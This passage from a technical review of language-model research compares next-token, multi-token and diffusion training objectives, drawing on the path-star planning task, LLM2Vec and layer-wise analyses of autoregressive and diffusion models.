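| Information about the unused path, relative to the dead end | 7.6 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The study finds no consistent difference between the objectives but a large difference between the tasks. However, its measurements of distance are relative to the highest value in each analysis, so they compare how quickly the information declines, not how much there is. The study could also miss a real difference because it uses a few coarse codes.

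This result may be compatible with the large effect that Zhong and colleagues found. Under ordinary training, losses at later positions already affect a token's hidden states at every layer except the last. Adding later tokens to the loss should therefore change the last layer most. Zhong and colleagues measured that layer, while this study left it out of its summary of the prompt. No one has compared all the layers of the same pair of models in this way.

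### The path-star task

Next-token training can also fail to produce look-ahead even when the task requires it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows how, using a task on path-star graphs, in which several arms of equal length lead away from a central node. The prompt lists the graph's edges in random order, then gives the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. The model must write the path from the centre to the goal.

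Suppose the arms are 5→7→4→2 and 5→3→8→6, and the goal is 2, so the answer is "5 7 4 2".

1. At "5", the model must predict "7". Two edges leave node 5, so it needs to know which arm ends at 2. The easy way to find out is to trace the path backwards, from 2 to 4 to 7.
2. At "7", it must predict "4". Only one edge leaves node 7, so the model can look it up in the list without considering the goal.
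3. At "4", it can look up "2" in the same way.

During training, the input contains the correct earlier tokens, even when the model would have predicted different ones. The model soon learns the lookup, and the losses at "7" and "4" fall almost to zero. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues.

Only the loss at "5" still rewards finding the route, and it gives little guidance. Tracing the path backwards takes several steps, and one wrong step leaves the model with no better than a random guess at the first node. With 10 possible operations at each of four steps, the model would have to find one sequence among 10,000, with no reward for getting part of it right.

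The cheat removes almost all of the pre-cached signal, the gradient from the losses at "7" and "4" that could have trained earlier states to store the route for later use. Once the lookup predicts those tokens almost perfectly, p − y is close to zero there, so almost no gradient flows back.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 and a recurrent network called Mamba until they fitted 200,000 examples perfectly. On new graphs with the same shape, all of them chose the right arm about as often as random guessing would. When the researchers supplied a wrong first node, most models followed that node's arm to its end almost every time, as a model relying on the cheat would.

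Two changes helped. One replaced the answer tokens in the input with a meaningless symbol, so there was nothing to look up. Some models then solved the easier graphs, learning the nodes nearest the goal first, but most failed to fit even the training data. The other change reversed the answer to "2 4 7 5", so that the model could find each token with a simple lookup. This worked much better, and even models trained from scratch solved the task. Both changes alter more than the objective, since the first also changes the input and the second changes the order of the text.

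### Multi-token prediction on the same task

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, left the input and the order of the answer unchanged. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, next-token models stayed at 50% accuracy. With 500,000 training examples, predicting one extra token raised this to 100%. The only addition to the network was a second output head, which the model doesn't use when it writes its answer.

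To find out how this works, the researchers studied a simplified two-layer transformer on arms with one intermediate node. The prompt ends with the goal and then the start.

1. In layer 1, the last position attends to the position before it and picks up the goal.
2. In layer 2, it finds the edge that leads to the goal and copies the node at the other end.

The token two places ahead is always the goal, which also appears one position back, so the extra loss can train layer 1 directly on its step. With only the next-token loss, the signal has to pass through layer 2, which at first averages over all positions. Huang and colleagues prove that this signal initially pushes layer 1 away from the goal, because the intermediate node is in the edge list but never at the goal's position. The proof depends on the extra head reading only layer 1, but they saw similar attention patterns in a standard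 eight-layer transformer on larger graphs.

They also tested whether multi-token training helps only by making the cheat less useful. In a binary tree, every node on the path has two outgoing edges, so looking up an edge never determines the next token. Next-token models began to learn this task and improved with more data, but multi-token models were still better in most settings. The gap was larger on a logic task that requires finding values that satisfy a set of conditions, where next-token training reached 10% and seven-token training reached 87%.

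### Solving it with next-token prediction

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, replies that the objective isn't the real obstacle. The experiments used small decoder-only transformers, which still failed on the original task, and then changed the training examples in several ways. Any one of these changes let the models solve at least some graphs:

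- hiding or replacing some of the answer tokens in the input
- training on certain branching trees and testing on path-star graphs
- choosing goals partway along an arm as well as at its end
- mixing arms of different lengths

The last two leave the cheat fully available, so the cheat can't be the only cause of the failure. According to Frydenlund, they supply easier versions of the same problem. When the goal is one step from the centre, the model needs only one lookup to choose the arm, and it can build on that when the goal is two steps away. The original task requires the complete search from the start and gives the model no signal for learning only part of it.

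The task also became easier to learn when each arm's edges appeared in sequence, even though they were still mixed with edges from other arms. When the order is random, the causal mask means the model needs different ways of linking two edges depending on which it reads first, so some of the difficulty comes from the architecture.

None of these methods worked well on larger graphs. Frydenlund also used fresh examples throughout training, put the question before the graph and used fewer node names. In a setup closer to the original, varying the goal succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. The results refute the claim that next-token prediction can't teach this search, but they don't show that it teaches it reliably. They also don't show what the hidden states contain, since the evidence comes from the models' answers.

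### Removing the causal mask

LLM2Vec (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) changes the training objective of an already trained model. It lets every position attend to the whole text, then briefly trains the model to fill in masked words. The model predicts each masked word from the state one position earlier, as it did in next-token prediction. An optional further stage trains the states to serve as sentence summaries.

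The resulting summaries are much better than those from the original models. But this is weak evidence about the objective, because the mask changes at the same time, and echo embeddings show that access to later words can help a lot without any retraining. Removing the mask without retraining changed the hidden states of Llama 2 7B considerably but left those of Mistral 7B almost the same. Evidently, two models trained to predict the next token can depend on the mask to very different degrees.

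### Diffusion language models

During training, a diffusion language model is given text with a random share of the tokens hidden, and it predicts those tokens from the text on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with all positions hidden and fills them in over several rounds rather than from left to right.

*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (Goel, Garrepalli et al., 2026) compares three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 is an ordinary next-token model, and LLaDA was trained as a diffusion model from the start. Dream's developers started with Qwen2.5's weights and continued training them as a diffusion model. For each layer, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between a position's hidden state before the layer and its hidden state after the layer.

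In LLaDA, similarity stayed above 0.95 through roughly the first 13 layers and was lowest in the last eight, so most of the change in direction came late. Qwen2.5 had no such plateau. When the researchers skipped six layers, LLaDA kept 94% of its score on school mathematics problems, while Qwen2.5 kept only 42% when they skipped four.

Goel and colleagues attribute these differences to the diffusion objective. But LLaDA and Qwen2.5 also differ in developer, training data and attention mask, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no closely matched pair of models to compare. Cosine similarity also measures only how much a state's direction changes between layers, not what the state contains.

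Dream is the more informative case because it started from Qwen2.5's weights. Despite its diffusion training, its similarity profile closely matched Qwen2.5's at every depth. Hidden states can therefore keep the pattern from next-token training after the objective changes, so a model's most recent objective may be a poor guide to how its layers are organised.

A model's overall profile can stay similar even when the way it performs a particular task changes. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied Dream and a diffusion model made from Llama 2 7B. For each task, they estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the answer, kept the 1,000 strongest connections and computed their average depth, weighted by contribution.

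| Task | Qwen2.5 | Dream | Llama 2 | Its diffusion version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a person named earlier | 17.5 | 20.4 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Give a later year than the one in the text | 18.7 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Combine numbers to reach a target | 16.5 | 4.8 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Fill a gap in a text | 13.7 | 3.8 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

The important connections moved to much earlier layers on the last two tasks, where the answer depends on the whole sequence. On the first task, which needs only the preceding text, they moved slightly later. The second task also needs only the preceding text, yet its connections moved four to six layers earlier, so whether a task needs the whole sequence doesn't fully explain the pattern.

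The two models in each pair have the same architecture and starting weights. But Kong and colleagues point out that the training data, the way the model receives its input and the course of training all changed along with the objective, so they attribute the shift to the conversion as a whole. They analysed only questions that both models answered correctly, about a fifth of the total for the number task.

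A cleaner test would train a next-token model and a masked diffusion model from scratch on the same text. Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, did this with 50 million tokens of children's stories, but compared training speed and the variety of the generated stories, not hidden states. Researchers using this design to study hidden states would still have to choose when in training to compare the models. In Vicentino's 20,000-step runs, the next-token model began overfitting at step 14,000, while the diffusion model was still improving at the end.
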